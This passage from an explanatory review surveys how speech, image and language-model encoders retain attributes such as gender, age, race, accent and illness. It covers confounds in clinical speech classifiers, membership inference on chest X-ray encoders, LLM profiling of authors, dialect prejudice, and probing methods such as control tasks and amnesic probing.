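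The researchers calculated how well, using a measure called AUC. This is the probability that a classifier gives a randomly chosen ill person a higher score than a randomly chosen healthy one, so guessing gives 0.5 and perfect separation gives 1. If the classifier's score for each person is the share of depressed people in their collection, then

AUC = P(p_j > p_k) + ½ P(p_j = p_k)

where p_j is the share in the collection of a random depressed person, and p_k the share in the collection of a random person without depression. For the five collections this comes to 0.697, without using any sound.

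Encoders make this shortcut available because they retain information about which collection a recording came from. Polak and colleagues tested five encoder representations and one set of conventional acoustic measurements, and probes identified the collection from each with at least 97.5% accuracy. Depression classifiers scored between 0.63 and 0.73 when the researchers mixed the collections, but between 0.43 and 0.48 when they tested on a collection left out of training. Differences in the share of depressed people across collections seem to explain most of this drop, since evening out those shares shrank the gap for WavLM from 0.21 to 0.02. Changes in language and questionnaire probably explain some of it.

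Encoders retain some information about age, which can also act as a proxy for illness because diseases such as dementia become more common with age. In a German group of older patients, Kopar and colleagues could distinguish Parkinson's disease from dementia with an AUC of 0.73 to 0.75 using only age, sex and education. The AUC of their speech classifiers fell to between 0.50 and 0.55 once they adjusted the scores for those three variables.

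### Acted, heard and felt emotion

Emotion scores depend on what the labels mean. In RAVDESS, a widely used collection, 24 actors speak the same short sentences in a series of assigned emotions, and each label is the emotion the actor was trying to convey. In IEMOCAP, ten speakers perform scripted and improvised scenes in pairs, and the labels record which emotion listeners heard. These speakers are also actors, although Bhalla and colleagues call IEMOCAP naturalistic and improvising is closer to conversation than reciting set sentences.

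A linear probe on Whisper's representations recognised emotions in the speech of unseen actors with an AUC of 0.87 for RAVDESS and 0.86 for IEMOCAP. A model built for emotion, emotion2vec+, reached 0.98 and 0.92, although its pretraining data included IEMOCAP. These scores are good evidence that encoders retain deliberately expressed emotion, but much weaker evidence about spontaneous speech, in which emotions are often mild or mixed and speakers may be trying to hide them.

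As with gender, asking a model directly can understate what a probe can read. In *What Do Speech Foundation Models Not Learn About Speech?*, Waheed, Atwany and colleagues (2024) prompted eight models to choose among seven emotions. The best of these older models, Qwen2-Audio, had an F1 score of 19.7%, compared with about 14% for random guessing.

Neither an actor's intention nor a listener's judgement shows what the speaker feels. A call-centre worker can sound cheerful and feel miserable. Scientists who object to inferring feelings from expressions argue that people express the same emotion in different ways and the same expression can have different causes. An angry person may shout, go quiet or become very polite, and a person may shout because of anger, excitement or a noisy room. Culture, the situation and personal habits all affect how people express themselves. The psychologist Lisa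 Feldman Barrett and four colleagues made the best-known version of this argument in a 2019 review of research on facial movements, where they concluded that a smile or a scowl is not a reliable sign of one particular emotion. Their evidence was about faces, so it applies to voices only by analogy.

Developers of emotion-recognition systems can reply that they are predicting expression, which is useful whatever the speaker feels. For example, a voice assistant that detects irritation can transfer the caller to a person. Developers can also argue that people learn something about feelings from voices even though they are often wrong, and that a system could do better by using context or comparing speakers with how they usually sound than by relying on a single clip.

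The argument from usefulness works for the assistant, but anyone who makes it concedes the disputed claim that a voice shows what the speaker feels. An employer who wants to know whether staff are unhappy needs information about their feelings (the EU bans most emotion recognition at work). A loose link between voice and feeling may well still carry information, but testing this requires speakers' own reports of how they felt, because agreement with listeners, however high, can't settle it.

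### What holds up for each condition

The most comparable results come from Bhalla and colleagues, who trained linear probes on 12 frozen encoders and tested them on people not in the training data. The table shows the best encoder for each condition. These scores are slightly optimistic because the best encoders were chosen using the test results.

| Condition | People tested | Best encoder | AUC | 95% interval, where given |
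|---|---|---|---|---|
| Aphasia | 42 | Qwen3-TTS-Tokenizer, an audio codec | 0.97 | 0.92 to 1.00 |
| Dysarthria, UASpeech collection | 28 | MMS, a multilingual speech model | 0.99 | |
| Dysarthria, TORGO collection | 15 | Whisper | 0.91 | |
| Parkinson's disease | 37 | AST, a classifier of everyday sounds | 0.82 | |
| Alzheimer's disease | 46 | Whisper | 0.75 | 0.59 to 0.89 |
| Depression | 56 | AST | 0.65 | 0.47 to 0.82 |

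Encoders clearly retain something that separates people with aphasia or dysarthria from healthy speakers, which is plausible because listeners can often hear the difference. For dysarthria, it is less clear how much of the score comes from the speech. In the TORGO collection, classifiers scored as well on silence as on speech, and Jouaiti and Ma cite earlier work that found recording artefacts in both TORGO and UASpeech. Most clinical collections also compare healthy people with people who have been ill for years, as Bhalla and colleagues note, so the scores are weak evidence of how well encoders capture mild or early cases.

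Probes can separate Parkinson's patients from healthy volunteers within one collection of recordings, but researchers have not shown that the signal is specific to Parkinson's. Kopar and colleagues tested nine encoders on recordings in Spanish, German and Czech. Accuracy fell by an average of 12.5 percentage points when they moved between quiet and noisy Spanish recordings, and by 16.3 when they trained on one language and tested on another. They also applied the classifiers to the German group with Parkinson's or dementia. Only 9 of 540 combinations of encoder, training collection and speaking task separated Parkinson's patients from healthy people even moderately well, and none of those 9 could tell Parkinson's from dementia. Because the group had 18 Parkinson's patients, the researchers describe this as a lack of evidence for specificity, not as evidence against it.

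**Alzheimer's disease.** After noise removal, accuracy within a collection is fairly consistently around 80%, although the interval in the table is wide. Again, the signal may not be specific to the disease. When Bhalla and colleagues trained a probe to detect Alzheimer's disease and applied it unchanged to people with aphasia, the best encoder reached an AUC of 0.94. The probe seems to detect disordered language in general, or something the two collections share.

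Published accuracy for detecting depression from speech is often high. *A multimodal feature fusion model integrating voice acoustic features* cites a meta-analysis of 105 studies in which the best accuracy per study averaged 0.81. Models do much worse when tested at a different site from the one where they were trained. Menne and colleagues studied 135 people at two German hospitals, using hand-designed speech measurements instead of an encoder. Their earlier model had separated patients from healthy people at the first hospital with an AUC of 0.93, but models trained there reached only 0.63 at the second. Longer pauses were associated with depression at both hospitals. In one storytelling task, patients' voices were rougher than those of healthy people at the first hospital but less rough at the second, which the researchers attribute to recording conditions.

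Wiley, Schwoebel and colleagues (2026) ran the strongest test of a general encoder in *Cross-Domain Transfer of Depression Voice Biomarkers Depends on the Outcome Instrument*. They took a model that its developers had fine-tuned from Whisper on calls from about 35,000 people and applied it unchanged to new groups. It reached an AUC of about 0.71 on two related collections of clinical-style interviews. Among 316 pregnant women who recorded themselves online, the AUC was 0.51 when depression was measured with a questionnaire that includes physical symptoms such as tiredness, which pregnancy also causes, and 0.65 with one that concentrates on mood.

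Wiley and colleagues had not planned the comparison between questionnaires, and they had altered the mood questionnaire's answer options. More than half of the women scored above the first questionnaire's threshold, although perinatal depression affects at most about 20% of pregnant people, which casts some doubt on the labels. The result is still a small test of felt emotion, because the women reported their own symptoms. The model's scores correlated with their answers about crying (r = 0.26) and sadness (r = 0.21), but only the correlation with crying remained significant after correction for multiple tests. A correlation of 0.26 accounts for about 7% of the variation in the answers, which is far too little to judge how any one woman felt.

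## Do image and text encoders retain personal attributes in the same way?

Image encoders retain sex, age and, less clearly, race, much as speech encoders retain gender and accent. Text contains no voice or body, so a language model can infer an author's attributes only from dialect, word choice and topic. Its inferences are much more accurate for some authors than for others.

Most of the detailed work on images uses medical scans, because hospitals record each patient's age, sex and often race, which gives researchers labels to test against.

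### Race in X-rays

Neural networks can be trained to predict a patient's self-reported race from medical images alone, although radiologists generally assumed that X-rays do not show race (Gichoya, Banerjee and colleagues, 2022, *AI recognition of patient race in medical imaging*). The AUC was 0.91 to 0.99 on X-rays from collections that the networks had not trained on, 0.87 to 0.96 on chest CT scans and 0.81 on mammograms.

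The researchers then tested whether age, sex, disease, body build or bone density explained the result. Body-mass index alone predicted race with an AUC of 0.55, and the diagnoses alone reached at most 0.61. Combining age, sex, disease and body build gave 0.65. Removing information about bone density left the AUC for identifying Black patients at about 0.95. One ninth of an image was usually almost as informative as the whole, so cropping out one region would not remove the signal. Even images shrunk to 4 by 4 pixels gave better results than chance.

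The result does not extend to every kind of scan. *Confounders mediate AI prediction of demographics in medical imaging* (2022) reports that networks could predict age and sex from ultrasound videos of the heart, including videos from other hospitals, but predicted race much less accurately. The race predictions seemed to come from other characteristics that differ between racial groups in large populations. X-rays may contain a signal that heart ultrasound lacks, or Gichoya and colleagues may have missed a confounder.

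Researchers trained all these networks to predict race. Their success shows that the information is in the image, but an encoder built for another purpose might still discard it.

### Encoders that nobody trained on demographics

Askari and Golnari (2026), in *Demographic Encoding Is Not Exposure*, tested three such encoders on chest X-rays. They sampled 15,000 patients from CheXpert, a public Stanford dataset, froze the encoders and trained linear probes on the average representation of each patient's images. The table gives the AUC for each attribute.

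| Encoder | What it learned from | Age, 4 groups | Race | Sex |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BiomedCLIP | biomedical images with accompanying text | 0.78 | 0.68 | 0.89 |
| DINOv2 | everyday photographs | 0.85 | 0.76 | 0.98 |
| RAD-DINO | DINOv2, trained further on X-rays | 0.90 | 0.78 | 1.00 |

On a second collection, from the US National Institutes of Health (NIH), the AUC was 0.72 to 0.87 for age and 0.94 to 1.00 for sex. That collection has no race labels.

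DINOv2's scores show that an encoder can retain these attributes without medical training. RAD-DINO's scores on CheXpert may be slightly too high because its training data included that dataset. The race scores are well below those of Gichoya and colleagues, as expected, since they come from a linear probe on frozen representations rather than a whole network trained to predict race.

A linear probe can also miss an attribute that a more flexible one finds. In *Fairness and Robustness of CLIP-Based Models for Chest X-rays*, Sourget, Restrepo and colleagues (2025) probed six encoders trained, like the model CLIP, to match images with their captions, which here were mostly radiology reports. For each encoder, they trained a linear probe and a multilayer probe, a small neural network that can also detect nonlinear patterns.

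| Encoder | Race, linear probe | Race, multilayer probe | Sex, linear probe | Sex, multilayer probe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BioViL | 0.45 | 0.70 | 0.79 | 0.88 |
| BioViL-T | 0.54 | 0.67 | 0.65 | 0.86 |
| CheXzero | 0.66 | 0.69 | 0.75 | 0.93 |
| MedCLIP | 0.67 | 0.75 | 0.59 | 0.94 |
| MedImageInsight | 0.78 | 0.80 | 0.98 | 0.97 |
| CXR-CLIP | 0.82 | 0.80 | 0.97 | 0.97 |

An auditor using only a linear probe would miss the information about race that BioViL retains and underestimate how much MedCLIP retains about sex. Two-dimensional plots of the representations were even more misleading, because they showed no pattern for any attribute.

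Encoders that are better at diagnosis do not necessarily retain more about race. CXR-CLIP was barely better than chance at detecting diseases without further training (mean AUC 0.54), yet the linear probe predicted race more accurately from CXR-CLIP than from any of the other encoders.

Captions are one way demographic information can get into an image encoder. Elhabebe, El-Baz and Liu (2026), in *FairEnc*, give examples of eye-clinic notes that open with the patient's age, race, ethnicity and sex. Training an encoder to match scans with such notes directly encourages it to represent those attributes. But captions can't be the only route, because RAD-DINO learned from images alone and retained the most demographic information of the three encoders that Askari and Golnari tested.

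### Does stronger encoding expose the patient?

Askari and Golnari tested whether a patient is easier to single out when a representation reveals more about them. They call a patient vulnerable if an attacker can tell that the patient's scans were used to train a disease classifier. This attack, called membership inference, is different from learning the patient's age or race, but membership can itself be sensitive. If a classifier was trained only on patients of a cancer clinic, being in its training data means having been a patient there.

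The researchers trained 200 small disease classifiers on each encoder's frozen representations. Each used a random half of the patients, so every patient was in the training data of exactly 100 classifiers. For each scan, they scored how confidently each classifier gave the correct labels. A classifier that has partly memorised a scan gives it a higher score, and the gap measures the leak:

θ = Φ((μ_in − μ_out) / √(σ_in² + σ_out²))

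Here μ_in and σ_in are the mean and standard deviation of the scan's scores from classifiers that trained on it, and μ_out and σ_out are the same for classifiers that did not. Φ converts the result into a probability, so θ is 0.5 when the attacker can only guess and 1 when the attacker is always right. If a scan's mean score is 1.2 from the first group and 0.8 from the second, and both standard deviations are 0.3, θ is about 0.83. A patient's vulnerability is the highest θ among their scans.

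Askari and Golnari measured how strongly an encoder represents a patient's attribute, such as race, by taking the probability that the probe gave to the patient's true group, adjusted for group size. They then correlated this with vulnerability for every combination of attribute, encoder and type of classifier, repeating most of the runs with different random splits. This gave 72 correlations on CheXpert, the largest of which was 0.035. Because a small correlation could mean that the data are too noisy, they also required its whole 95% confidence interval to lie between −0.1 and 0.1, and all 72 correlations met this requirement.

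On the NIH collection, 22 of 28 passed. The six failures all concerned age, and in each, patients whose age was easier to read were slightly less vulnerable.

The size of the classifier and the length of its training made far more difference. With RAD-DINO, the attacker's AUC was 0.69 against a linear classifier and 0.91 against a larger one trained for 30 passes through the data, although the larger one was no better at diagnosis. Stopping the larger classifier's training after five passes brought the AUC back down to 0.69. Patients with unusual scans or rare findings were also more vulnerable to the attack.

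Erasing the directions that predict age, race and sex hardly changed the attacker's success (0.907 before and 0.913 after, for the larger classifier on RAD-DINO), but it reduced the difference in missed diagnoses between age groups. Before erasure, classifiers on BiomedCLIP missed illness in patients under 40 more often than in the largest age group, by 16.7 percentage points. Erasure cut this gap to 5.4 points. On RAD-DINO the gap fell only from 13.6 to 10.1 points.

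This is good evidence that removing demographics would not protect people against membership inference, at least for small classifiers on frozen encoders. It gives no reason to worry less about attribute inference, which Song and Shmatikov demonstrated with intercepted representations.

### Shortcut or shared biology?

The change in misdiagnosis suggests that classifiers use age, but it doesn't show why. Glaucoma, a disease of the optic nerve, becomes much more common with age, and both glaucoma and ageing change the appearance of the optic disc, where the nerve leaves the eye. A classifier might flag people because their eyes look old, a shortcut that would be unfair to healthy older patients. It might also detect real signs of disease that resemble signs of age. Erasing age would lower accuracy in both cases.

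Sharma (2026), in *Shortcut or Overlap?*, proposed a way to tell them apart. The first step is ordinary erasure. The direction for age is the average representation of patients aged 60 or over minus the average for younger patients, and the direction for sex is the equivalent difference between men and women. With these directions, made perpendicular and of length one, as the rows of a table D, the erased representation is

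x̃ = (I − DᵀD)x

which is x without the part that lies along the two directions. Sharma then retrained the disease probe on x̃ and measured how much AUC it lost.

Sharma then paired each ill patient with a healthy patient of the same sex whose age differed by at most two years, and ran the erasure again on the pairs alone. Age and sex no longer predict the diagnosis in this group, so erasing them should not worsen predictions if they served only as a shortcut, but it still should if the disease itself looks like ageing.

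The third step is a null comparison. Removing any two directions can lower accuracy somewhat, so Sharma also shuffled the ages and sexes among patients, erased the resulting meaningless directions and subtracted the average loss. At an early layer of one model, erasing the real directions lowered AUC by 0.023 on X-rays matched for age, which looks like an overlap, but erasing the shuffled ones lowered it by 0.024.

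Sharma applied the test to six encoders, three on photographs of the retina and three on chest X-rays, with two diseases or collections each. The table shows the range across the three encoders in each group.

| Disease and collection | AUC lost, all patients | Extra loss after matching |
|---|---|---|
| Glaucoma, PAPILA (420 eyes) | 0.032 to 0.090 | none (79 pairs, matched on age only) |
| Glaucoma, ODIR-5K (6,713 eyes) | 0.008 to 0.022 | less than 0.001 |
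| Enlarged heart or fluid around the lungs, NIH X-rays | 0.013 to 0.026 | less than 0.001 |

Sharma concludes that the classifiers used age and sex as shortcuts in all 12 cases. Matching on age alone would have left a small loss in four of them, and matching on both age and sex removed it.

The conclusion is plausible, but the test can miss an overlap when the classifier can rebuild the erased signal from related directions. Sharma checked the test by shifting the representations of ill patients along the age direction to create a known overlap. The test detected this overlap on X-rays. On retinal images, however, a shift of half a standard deviation raised the loss across all patients to 0.125 but the extra loss after matching to only 0.007, because the classifier rebuilt most of the erased signal.

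Other evidence from the same study supports the shortcut interpretation for PAPILA, where the healthy volunteers were younger than the patients. Among healthy eyes, the ten with the highest glaucoma scores were from people 15 years older than those with the ten lowest, but the two groups had similar estimates of the main physical sign doctors look for. Retraining part of the encoder on PAPILA left its accuracy unchanged but raised the correlation between glaucoma score and age in healthy eyes from 0.26 to between 0.47 and 0.50.

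How much an encoder retained about age did not predict how much the classifier relied on age. On PAPILA, a probe explained 65% of the variation in age from RETFound, an encoder trained on retinal images, and 34% from DINOv2. But erasing age reduced performance more for DINOv2 (by 0.090) than for RETFound (by 0.057).

### Inferring an author from text

A language model can infer an author's background from small clues. In an example from *Beyond Memorization* (Staab, Vero and colleagues, 2023), someone complains about waiting for a "hook turn" on the way to work. GPT-4 inferred that the writer lives in Melbourne, where hook turns are common.

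Staab and colleagues collected 5,814 comments by 520 Reddit users and read them to label eight of the users' personal attributes. GPT-4's first guess was right 85.5% of the time overall, and 97.8% for sex, 86.2% for location, 78.3% for age and 62.5% for income. The researchers estimated that the model cost a hundredth as much as human readers would.

These figures are weaker evidence of inference than they look. The researchers picked forums where personal details were likely to come up, and they kept only labels they were fairly sure of after reading the same comments. GPT-4 therefore had to match careful human readers on posts that revealed something. *Automated Profile Inference with Language Model Agents* (2025) reports 85% to 100% accuracy for an automated profiling tool, depending on the tool's confidence, but it has a similar weakness because two of the researchers judged which answers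 were correct.

Self-reported labels are a harder test. Zaman and Garimella (2026), in *Inferential Privacy Leakage in Anonymized Conversational AI Logs*, obtained the complete ChatGPT histories of 1,057 people in Brazil, India, Nigeria and Pakistan, who also reported their age, gender and country. The researchers removed messages in which people described themselves and asked Llama 3.3, an openly available language model, to infer the three attributes from the remaining messages. Its F1 score, weighted by group size, was 0.86 for country, 0.76 for gender and 0.51 for four age brackets. The first 5% of a history, about 50 messages on average, contained most of the signal for country and gender. Some of the remaining messages may have mentioned local places or institutions, which would make country the easiest of the three to infer.

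Average accuracy does not show which groups a model misclassifies. Llama classified half of the women as men, placed about half of the Pakistani users in the wrong country, often the United States or Britain, and did not correctly identify any user aged 45 or over. Zaman and Garimella read 600 of its explanations and found four recurring assumptions, including that technical questions come from men and fluent English from Americans. In *LLM Recommenders Produce Demographic Inequality Through Content Preferences* (2026), Claude guessed the race of social media users from their posts with 79% accuracy, but 79% of the users were White. It correctly identified 96% of the White users and was close to chance on everyone else.

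A single conversation often reveals very little about the user. In *Topics as Proxies for Sociodemographics*, Neplenbroek, Sarti and colleagues (2026) gave Kimi K2.6, a large Chinese model, conversations between volunteers and chatbots and asked it to infer seven attributes of each volunteer. It did better than always guessing the most common group on only two, gender and English proficiency. The researchers also trained linear probes on the internal representations of two smaller models, which is the closest equivalent to the speech experiments. The probes usually did better than guessing in some later layers, but their macro-F1 scores on the larger dataset mostly stayed below 0.3.

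Inferring personal attributes tends to look more accurate in studies of invented people. *Privacy Leakage from Recurrent State in LLM Inference* (2026) reports that an attacker who never saw the text could estimate its author's age to within 6.6 years on average, using a small sample of numbers from a Qwen model's internal state. Always guessing the median age gave an average error of 11.3 years. However, the 300 authors were characters played by language models, which may write more stereotypically than real people. *Which Answer Did the Seventeen-Year-Old Write?* (2026) tested real texts whose style did not fit the writer's age, and six leading models misjudged the ages. It used only three texts, so it shows that the error happens but not how often.

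### Dialect prejudice

A model can treat people differently because of how they write without ever naming a group. Hofmann, Kalluri and colleagues (2024), in *AI generates covertly racist decisions about people based on their dialect*, adapted a method from linguistics in which listeners judge the same content in two dialects. They took tweets in African American English and their translations into standard American English. One pair begins "I be so happy when I wake up from a bad dream" and "I am so happy when I wake up from a bad dream". They put each version into a sentence such as "a person who says t tends to be", where t is the tweet, and computed

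P(x | v(t))

which is the probability that the model continues the sentence v(t) with a word x such as "intelligent" or "lazy". Because each pair has the same meaning, a difference in probability comes from the dialect. The researchers also ran the test with unpaired tweets, which is more realistic because dialect and topic go together, and the results were consistent overall.

Across 12 models, from GPT-2 to GPT-4, the words most strongly linked to African American English were more negative than any stereotypes psychologists had recorded among Americans since 1933. When asked explicitly about African Americans, the newer models gave mostly positive words. In hypothetical trials where the only evidence was a tweet by the defendant, the models convicted in 68.7% of cases when the tweet was in African American English and 62.1% when it was in standard English. For a defendant guilty of murder,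 they chose the death penalty in 27.7% of cases for African American English and 22.8% for standard English. Texts in Appalachian English or with random errors did not produce the same pattern, so a general bias against non-standard writing doesn't explain it.

The trials are artificial and the models are now old, but the prejudice has not gone away. Abdullah and Orji (2026), in *From a River in Gilead to the Inference Distributions*, found it in judgements about housing, and for Nigerian Standard English and Nigerian Pidgin. According to *Side-by-side Comparison Amplifies Dialect Bias in Language Models* (2026), it gets worse when a model directly compares texts in two dialects, as a system ranking applicants might. *LLMs Silently Correct African American English* (2026) reports that all six models it tested preferred to continue African American English text in standard English.

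Training may be part of the cause. *Dialect vs Demographics* (2026) cites estimates that African American English makes up between 0.007% and 0.18% of the documents in major training collections. It also cites a finding that reward models, which score a language model's answers during training, are about 4% less accurate on text in this dialect.

The topic of a conversation can influence an answer more than the user's dialect does. Neplenbroek and colleagues added questions about salaries, benefits, and legal and medical matters to their volunteers' conversations and compared the advice. Where recommended salaries differed significantly between the most distinct groups, the difference averaged about $360, but individual conversations could shift the figure by up to $20,000. The topic predicted the advice better than who the person was. For example, someone who had been discussing job hunting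 got a different figure from someone who had been discussing travel. Topics differ between groups, so they can still act as a weak proxy for group membership.

### Does transcribing speech remove the speaker?

If text reveals its author, a transcript should reveal something about the speaker. *SPARC* (Tsaprazlis, Yi and colleagues, 2026) measured how much transcripts reveal, using podcasts by more than 12,500 speakers. The study gave language models a passage of about 200 words and 20 other utterances, and asked whether both came from the same person, or from two people of the same sex, age group or accent. The table shows GPT-5-mini's equal error rate (the error rate when false matches and missed matches are equally common) on one of the two podcast collections. Guessing gives 50%. In the last column, both texts come from the same episode, so the topic is less useful as a clue.

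| Question | Different episodes | Same episode |
|---|---|---|
| Same person? | 28.5% | 34.5% |
| Same accent (North American or other)? | 26.8% | 35.0% |
| Same sex? | 37.7% | 43.7% |
| Same age group? | 45.9% | 49.6% |

Transcribing therefore removes most of the information about the speaker, but not all of it. For comparison, Chung and colleagues' representations of sound gave an equal error rate of 3.43% for speaker identity, though on different recordings. An average can also understate the risk to individuals. When the threshold was set so that only 1% of pairs from different people counted as a match, GPT-5-mini linked 27.7% of the pairs from the same person.

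The accent result is surprising because a transcript contains no pronunciation. Tsaprazlis and colleagues did not determine which words revealed the accent. Possible clues include regional vocabulary, personal facts such as where someone lives, and speech-recognition errors that depend on accent. Models generated the study's labels from the recordings. When people checked 50 recordings per attribute, they agreed with the labels 98% of the time on sex, 88% on accent and only 64% on age, so the failure on age may partly reflect poor labels.

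When a voice assistant passes only a transcript to its language model, the transcript predicts the user's sex weakly and their age hardly at all, whereas a probe on the audio gets the sex right nearly every time. The transcript preserves accent and identity better, and a long record of conversations would presumably reveal more than 200 words do.

### Relevance and route

In medicine, an attribute that an encoder retains unasked may still be relevant. A doctor who suspects glaucoma would want to know the patient's age, and removing age from an encoder can shift errors from one group to another. In Askari and Golnari's experiment with BiomedCLIP, erasing age reduced missed illness in patients under 40, as intended. But among patients aged 80 and over, the rate of missed illness went from 2.7 percentage points below that of the largest age group to 3.5 points above it. Hospitals usually have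 the patient's age on file, so a developer who wants a model to use it can supply it as an explicit input, which also makes its effect easier to check.

In writing and transcripts, the clues are part of what the person chose to say. Software can change the pitch of a voice without changing the words, but it can't hide a dialect or a topic in text without changing the message. Staab and colleagues ran Reddit comments through a commercial anonymiser that deletes names, places, dates and ages, and GPT-4 still located 55% of the writers, down from 86%. Deletion worked best where people had stated the attribute outright, cutting accuracy by 41 points, compared with only 8 points for the clues that human readers had found hardest to interpret.

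Releasing less text makes speakers a little harder to match across episodes. When Tsaprazlis and colleagues shortened the passage from 200 words to 50, GPT-5-mini's error rate on this task rose from 28.5% to 35.0%, still well below chance.

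## What does a successful probe prove?

Most of the evidence so far consists of probe scores. A probe may score well by memorising voices or by responding to something that accompanies the attribute. Even if the probe does detect the attribute, the model may not use it. An auditor has to test for each of these possibilities separately.

### A probe can learn random labels

A representation contains so much detail about a recording that a probe can sometimes learn a completely meaningless labelling. Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, proposed measuring this with a control task, in which the same probe learns random labels from the same representations. They then computed

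selectivity = accuracy on real labels − accuracy on random labels

Their experiments were on text. They gave every word in the vocabulary a random part-of-speech tag that stayed the same wherever the word appeared. Grammar doesn't help predict such a tag, so the probe has to recognise the word and memorise its tag.

With voices, the equivalent is a coin toss for each speaker. Suppose 200 people record 20 clips each, and a probe trained on some of each person's clips identifies native-speaker status correctly in 94% of the rest. The researcher then tosses a coin for each person, labels all of that person's clips with the result, and trains the probe again. Guessing would give 50%, but the probe scores 70%, which it can only do by recognising individual voices. Its selectivity is 94 − 70 = 24 percentage points. If it had scored 91% on the coin tosses, its selectivity would be 3 points, and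 the 94% would be very weak evidence that the encoder retains native-speaker status.

Hewitt and Liang probed ELMo, a 2018 language model, for parts of speech and found differences of about this size between probes that looked equally good.

| Probe | Real labels | Random labels | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 97.2% | 71.2% | 26.0 |
| One hidden layer, 1,000 units | 97.3% | 92.8% | 4.5 |
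| One hidden layer, 10 units | 97.2% | 80.6% | 16.6 |

Shrinking the probe's hidden layer improved selectivity, but dropout, the most popular way to restrain such probes, did not do so reliably. ELMo's layers also ranked differently by selectivity than by accuracy. The linear probe was slightly more accurate on the first layer than on the second (97.2% against 96.6%), but it was more selective on the second (31.4 against 26.0). Small differences in accuracy are therefore poor evidence of where in a model an attribute is strongest, and gender accuracy often differs only slightly between layers.

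Hewitt and Liang's control task always gives a word the same tag, whereas in real language a word such as *love* can be a noun or a verb. *Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure* (2020) objects that this makes the control a trivial memory exercise. *Information-Theoretic Probing with Minimum Description Length* (2020) replaces accuracy with the number of bits needed to transmit the labels to someone who already has the representations. The count includes the probe itself, so memorising the labels takes more bits.

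### Speakers on both sides of the split

In the coin-toss example, the probe could rely on voices it had been trained on, as Yeh and colleagues' depression classifier did. Accent and emotion scores also fall when the test speakers are new. In *Revisiting Accent Classification with DistilHuBERT*, He and Beigi (2026) fine-tuned a smaller version of HuBERT to recognise the first language of 24 people speaking English, four for each of six languages. Accuracy was 100% when they split clips at random between training and test, but 81.4% when they held out one speaker per language in each of four rounds. Even the lower figure is based on few people, because the model learned each accent from only three voices per round.

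Baah-Mensah and Owusu (2026), in *Beyond Accuracy*, made the same comparison for emotion recognition. They retrained models from five published papers, once with the same speakers in the training and test data and once with new speakers in the test data. Accuracy was between 6.9 and 63.1 percentage points lower on new speakers. The table shows two of the models, a classifier on frozen wav2vec 2.0 representations and a small convolutional network trained from scratch.

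| Collection | Speakers | wav2vec 2.0, shared | wav2vec 2.0, new | From scratch, shared | From scratch, new |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| RAVDESS | 24 | 84.7% | 70.8% | 84.7% | 36.9% |
| EMO-DB | 10 | 96.8% | 89.9% | 92.5% | 54.9% |
| SAVEE | 4 | 84.4% | 58.8% | 88.1% | 25.0% |

Baah-Mensah and Owusu suggest that wav2vec 2.0 lost less because its representations may depend little on the speaker. That is unlikely, since other researchers have identified speakers from wav2vec 2.0 almost perfectly. Pretraining may instead make emotion so easy to read that the classifier gains less from memorising voices. A small drop can also mean that a model learned little, as with one network in the audit that never got above 62%.

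Part of the inflation came from data augmentation. Several of the papers made pitch-shifted or noisy copies of their clips before splitting the data, which put altered copies of training clips into the test set.

Having the same people in the training and test data matters less when the dataset is large. *Privacy-Preserving Deep Joint Source-Channel Coding with In-Loop Concept Erasure* (2026) reports identical accuracy (0.862) with and without shared identities on photographs of about 10,000 people. On spoken commands, accuracy was 0.931 on new speakers and 0.925 with a random split. Health and accent collections are rarely that large, so an auditor should separate speakers by default. If a probe still overfits to its training speakers, Herron and colleagues' reversed-gradient probe is a further safeguard.

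### Something that goes with the attribute

If volunteers in each country used different microphones, a probe for country could work by detecting the microphone. Testing on new speakers would not expose this, just as it did not expose the ventilation hum in the clinic example. High selectivity would not rule it out either, because a probe that detects microphones would also do much better on real labels than on random ones. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a survey of interpretability research, nonetheless describes high selectivity as a sign that the representation genuinely encodes the property.

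One remedy is to measure how well the suspected correlate predicts the attribute on its own. *Do Speech Representations Preserve Regional Accent Across Read and Spontaneous Speech?* (2026) did this for a probe that sorted speakers into nine regions. Scores are the share of each region's clips that the probe got right, averaged over the regions, so guessing gives 0.11. Age and sex alone gave a score of 0.141. Whisper's representations gave 0.489, and adding age and sex to them made no difference. The microphone mattered more. The score fell from 0.36 when training and test clips came from matching microphones to 0.27 when they did not. Some of the apparent accent signal therefore came from the equipment, but most of the margin over chance remained.

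Another remedy is a control task that matches the suspected shortcut. *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) probed the internal states of language models during step-by-step reasoning. A state's position in the chain already predicted its label, so the control shuffled the real labels among states at the same position. This kept the link between position and label but removed any other link between states and labels. All 50 probes at the layers of interest still outperformed their controls. A speech researcher could similarly shuffle labels within each recording site, since Jouaiti and Ma could identify sites from clinical recordings.

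A probe trained on pooled accent collections can take the same shortcut as one trained on pooled depression collections, recognising the collection instead of the attribute. *The Anatomy of an ASR Hallucination* (2026) used an eight-way accent probe with six groups of non-native speakers from one collection, Americans from a second and Europeans from a third. The probe could identify the Americans and Europeans by recognising their collections. Those two groups also separated slightly on another measure, which the paper attributes to differences between collections as well as accent.

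Classifiers in everyday use can have the same problem. *Mitigating Accent-Language Confusion in Self-Supervised Speech Representations for Language Identification* (2026) tested a language-identification model on non-native English from three collections, and the model labelled 14%, 57% and 93% of the clips as English. It had partly learned to identify accents, so it mislabelled most of the other clips as the speaker's first language or a related one, such as Catalan for Spanish-accented English.

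If a probe relies on a correlate of an attribute, whether that matters depends on the claim. If a probe for gender works by reading pitch, an eavesdropper can still learn the speaker's gender, so the privacy risk is the same, but the probe's success would not show that the model represents gender as such. *Voice, Bias, and Coreference* (2025) examined which frequencies a speech-translation model relied on when it chose masculine or feminine words for the speaker. The model used information from across the frequency range, especially the two lowest resonances of the vocal tract, not just pitch.

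### Readable but unused

Billa tested whether audio language models use what they retain by erasing it. Elazar, Ravfogel and colleagues (2020), in *Amnesic Probing*, had already done this with a language model for text, measuring how much worse it became at its own task. They trained a linear probe with weights W to predict a property, then replaced each representation h with Ph, where P is a projection chosen so that

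WPh = 0

The probe now gets no information from the representation. Other directions may still predict the property, so they trained a new probe on what remained and repeated the procedure until no linear probe could do appreciably better than always guessing the most common answer.

They applied the method to the last layer of BERT, a language model with 768 numbers per representation, and measured how often BERT still predicted the right word. Like Billa, they compared this with the result of erasing the same number of random directions.

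| Property | Probe accuracy | Directions erased | Words right before | Words right after | After erasing random directions |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Part of speech (12 classes) | 92.3% | 264 | 94.1% | 61.9% | 89.7% |
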